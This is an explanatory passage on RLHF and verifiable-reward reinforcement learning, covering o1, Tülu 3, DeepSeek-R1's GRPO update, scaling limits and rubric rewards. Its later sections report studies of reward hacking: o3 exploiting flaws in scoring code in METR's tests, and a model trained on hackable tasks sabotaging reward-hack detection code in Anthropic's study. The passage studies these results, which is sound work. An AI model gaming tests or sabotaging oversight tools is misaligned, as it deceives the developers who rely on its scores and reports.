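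Karpathy's phrase "vibe check" fits the 2017 game experiments, where contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, but it doesn't fit WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using web pages. WebGPT's contractors worked from a 17-page manual and spent about ten minutes on each comparison, with the model's citations to help them. If RLHF is only as good as the judgments behind it, this kind of effort can improve it a great deal, and "vibe check" describes careless RLHF better than RLHF in general.

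Karpathy could reply that even careful raters leave the network open to adversarial examples. New comparisons help, but it is expensive to keep collecting careful ones. Raters made 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game in about five hours. At ten minutes each, the same number would take more than 900 hours. Careful instructions also bring RLHF closer to what Karpathy wanted. A rater who approves code only after running it is reporting the result of a test, and a program can run the same test on every response for far less money.

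## Did verifiable rewards deliver the RL that Karpathy wanted?

For math and programming, verifiable rewards delivered much of what Karpathy wanted. Within six months of his post, developers were training language models for thousands of steps against answer keys and tests, and the models kept improving. His harder examples, such as summaries and jokes, still lack such a reward. Models can also game a program that checks their work, though in different ways than they game a reward model.

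### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced its model o1 on September 12, 2024, five weeks after Karpathy's post. The company had used large-scale RL to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for RL. OpenAI did not describe the reward in the announcement, but Karpathy later called o1 the first demonstration of RLVR.

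Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name that November in *Tülu 3* and published their full recipe. They kept the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a program that gives a reward only when it can confirm that a response is correct. Their roughly 30,000 prompts were school word problems, competition problems and instructions with checkable constraints. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, RLVR brought modest gains, raising their 8-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 87.6% on the word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the competition problems. Adding a reward model's score to the program's reward made the results worse on the word problems and noisier overall.

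In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much further the method could go. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning. The second, R1, went through several further stages that made its output more readable and more useful for general conversation.

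### One update on a math problem

Suppose the policy receives a contest problem whose answer is 204. One update in DeepSeek's method has four steps.

1. The policy writes 16 separate solutions.

2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with 204. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Suppose four of the solutions are right.

3. The algorithm, called group relative policy optimization, compares each reward r with the others in the group:

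A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one.

4. The update makes every token in the four right solutions more likely and every token in the twelve wrong ones less likely. A cap on the size of each change and a small KL penalty keep training stable.

A plays the same role here as Ψ in the general RL update rule. If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero, so the policy learns only from problems that it solves some of the time. DeepSeek gave a second reward, left out here, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

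With verifiable rewards, no neural network judges the answers, so the policy has none to fool. A solution that trails off into "dhdhdhdh", the string that fooled Karpathy's LLM judge, gets no reward because it does not match the correct answer.

### What DeepSeek gained

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took its most common answer to each problem. Its solutions grew longer, and as it learned to recheck its work, it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. The pretraining data ran to July 2024, so it could have included the AIME problems, although DeepSeek filtered out text that matched its test questions. But R1-Zero also solved 88.1% of the problems in a Chinese olympiad held after that date.

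The length of R1-Zero's training run matters most for Karpathy's argument that RLHF has to stop early. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, about 5.3 million in all, while InstructGPT trained for 500 steps of the same size. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy every 400 steps. This penalty slowed the policy's movement but, unlike the one in RLHF, did not tie it to its starting point.

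Guo and colleagues say they avoided neural reward models in reasoning training because they had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale RL, which is much the same reason Karpathy gives. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

Guo and colleagues did use learned rewards to make R1 more helpful and safer. R1's final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, and they used preference rewards only in the last 400, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run they present as a warning, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. They chose 400 steps as a precaution, so we can't tell from that number exactly when hacking would have begun. The final R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely more than R1-Zero.

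### How far can RLVR take a model?

RLVR can keep improving a model for a long time, but each training recipe eventually runs into diminishing returns, even when the policy cannot easily fool the reward. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare recipes. Performance followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then leveling off. Some changes to a recipe raised the ceiling, while many others only helped the model approach it faster. The curve was regular enough that they could use the early part of a run to predict the results of training for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as much as R1-Zero used.

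Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR adds new abilities or makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, models trained with RLVR beat the base models they started from. With enough attempts, the base models overtook them.

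A simple case shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But over 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only the first.

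DeepSeek's account partly supports this. Guo and colleagues say that their pretrained model had already seen a great deal of mathematical reasoning and could produce plausible solutions, from which RL picked out the good ones. But in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that after more than 2,000 steps of RL on varied tasks, their small model solved some problems that its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The two results are compatible if short runs mostly sharpen existing skills and longer, more varied runs sometimes combine those skills into new ones. In practice, going from solving a problem 2% of the time to 90% matters a great deal, especially to a user who can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

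### Karpathy's later views

Karpathy had doubts about RL even after these results. In August 2025, in a post that *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he was "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically". An environment is a setting in which a model can act and see what happens, such as a simulated website or a software project. He called reward functions "super sus" and said that people do not use RL to solve intellectual problems. He hoped for other methods, such as having a model store lessons as text instead of changing its weights. The Decoder reported that he still expected RL fine-tuning to "continue to grow substantially".

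He thought the main practical problem was building a large, varied set of good environments. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* (2025) argues that better environments are unlikely to produce a sudden jump, because they probably already account for a substantial part of the progress since late 2024.

In October he told Patel that RL is "terrible", though everything before it was "much worse". He was criticizing the update, so his complaint would apply even with a perfect reward. A model may work on a problem for minutes and take several wrong turns before it finds the answer. RL then makes every token of that solution more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the solution and work out which parts had helped.

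Karpathy is right that RL gets little information from each solution. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, and R1-Zero's solutions could be more than 30,000 tokens long. But the errors tend to cancel out over many solutions. In the example above, suppose half of the right solutions and half of the wrong ones contain the same useless detour. The two right solutions that contain it push its probability up by 2 × 1.73, and the six wrong ones push it down by 6 × 0.58, which is almost the same amount. RL can therefore learn to ignore the detour, but it needs many attempts. Karpathy's objection shows that RL is wasteful, which is a different fault from the one he found in RLHF.

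A more detailed reward could grade each step of a solution. Karpathy noted that this is hard to automate, because a program can check a final answer against a key but has no key for partial solutions. Labs were trying LLM judges to grade the steps, which brings back a scorer that the policy can fool.

His essay *Verifiability*, from November 2025, sets out when RL should work. The model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each. He expected rapid progress on tasks that meet these conditions, possibly beyond the level of top experts, and slower progress on creative and strategic work. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December, Karpathy (2025) credited RLVR with most of the year's progress in capabilities. He wrote that its "objective (non-gameable) reward functions" allow much longer optimization than RLHF does,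 and that RLVR had used computing power originally meant for pretraining.

He kept to this view in 2026. In a March podcast he said that machines would gradually take over verifiable fields, according to Wallstreetcn's *Latest! Karpathy's in-depth interview of ten thousand words* (2026). In a talk that April he contrasted models' skill at code and math with their poor advice on whether to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, an example that *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* recounts. According to a MarketNews summary, he said in the same talk that a model's ability also depends on which tasks the laboratories chose to emphasize in training.

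### Can a model game a verifiable reward?

"Non-gameable" is too strong a description of verifiable rewards, and it is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's remark about "super sus" reward functions four months earlier. His December review also gives a reason to doubt it, since he wrote there that he had lost trust in benchmarks because they are verifiable. Laboratories can therefore build training tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks, and a model can score very well without becoming as capable as its scores suggest.

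What a policy can get away with depends on the check.

| Check | What passing confirms | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answer | The final answer is right | The reasoning may be faulty, or the answer a lucky guess |
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested cases | The code may fail on other cases, or interfere with the tests |
| Formal proof | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | The theorem may not express the intended problem |

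The first RLVR experiments showed a mild form of the problem. Lambert and colleagues found that as the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all their tests usually fell. Some runs scored higher on the word problems than the model they released, but tended to score lower on other tests. The checker was accurate, but it measured only part of what they wanted. They tested the model every 40 to 100 steps and kept the best version, much as an RLHF team would.

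Programming tests allow more direct cheating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%, on a set of AI research tasks. It exploited flaws in the scoring code or interfered with the setup. On a broader set of software tasks, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 runs. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the whole scoring program. These results show that a capable model can find flaws in tests written by experts, but METR tested a finished model, so they don't show how often o3 had earned rewards by cheating in training.

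Anthropic studied what happens when training does reward such cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and its behavior got worse in other ways too. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had made hacking easy to discover, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often it arises by itself. But it shows that a flawed test can cause harm beyond a few bad programs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated.

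Developers can make tests harder to cheat. DeepSeek, for example, generated extra test cases for its programming problems and kept the ones that exposed errors in faulty submissions. This is similar to patching a reward model, but a programmer can read a test and see what it misses, which nobody can do with a network of billions of parameters.

Formal proof comes closest to a reward that a policy cannot game. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks every step of a proof, so a lucky guess or an argument with a gap earns no reward. Google DeepMind used RL with Lean as the checker to train AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems into Lean by hand. That translation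 is the remaining weak point, because if it leaves out a condition, a policy can earn the full reward by proving an easier theorem.

### Summaries, jokes and vague questions

Karpathy's 2024 post listed several tasks that lack an objective reward. One of them, rewriting Java code in Python, is now fairly easy to check, because a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Summaries, jokes and vague questions remain hard to score, and training on math does not reliably help with them. OpenAI reported that human judges strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for math and coding, but not for some language tasks. DeepSeek said it could not build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, and used supervised examples and only a few hundred steps of RL for them.

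One way to extend RL to these tasks is to break a vague judgment into a rubric, a list of specific, weighted criteria. A rubric for a summary might give 5 points for stating the article's main finding, 5 for adding nothing the article does not support, 3 for mentioning its main limitation and 2 for staying under 100 words. A summary that omits the limitation but meets the other criteria earns 12 of 15 points, or a reward of 0.8. A program can check the word count, but an LLM judge has to assess the other criteria.

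Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on medical questions this way. It scored roughly 30% higher on a health benchmark than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer only an overall rating. That benchmark also uses a language model to grade answers against rubrics, so it may share some of the reward's blind spots. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found reward hacking in their early runs and added a rubric that penalizes responses for flattering the user or praising themselves. Narrow questions leave a judge less room for error than a request for an overall score, but the judge is still a neural network, and training still pushes the policy toward whatever answers the judge scores highly.

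DeepSeek's results show how hard it is to tell whether a learned reward has worked. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model, which used the judging instructions from a benchmark called Arena-Hard. R1's final stage of training then raised its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. Some of that gain may have come from training R1 to write answers that a similar judge rates highly. Human votes on Arena are better evidence that the answers were good, and R1 tied for first place there in January 2025 after a correction for style.

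Jokes are harder still, because writing a good rubric would require defining what makes something funny. Scoring each joke separately also doesn't reward the policy for telling different ones. Karpathy complained to Patel in 2025 that ChatGPT "only has like three jokes".
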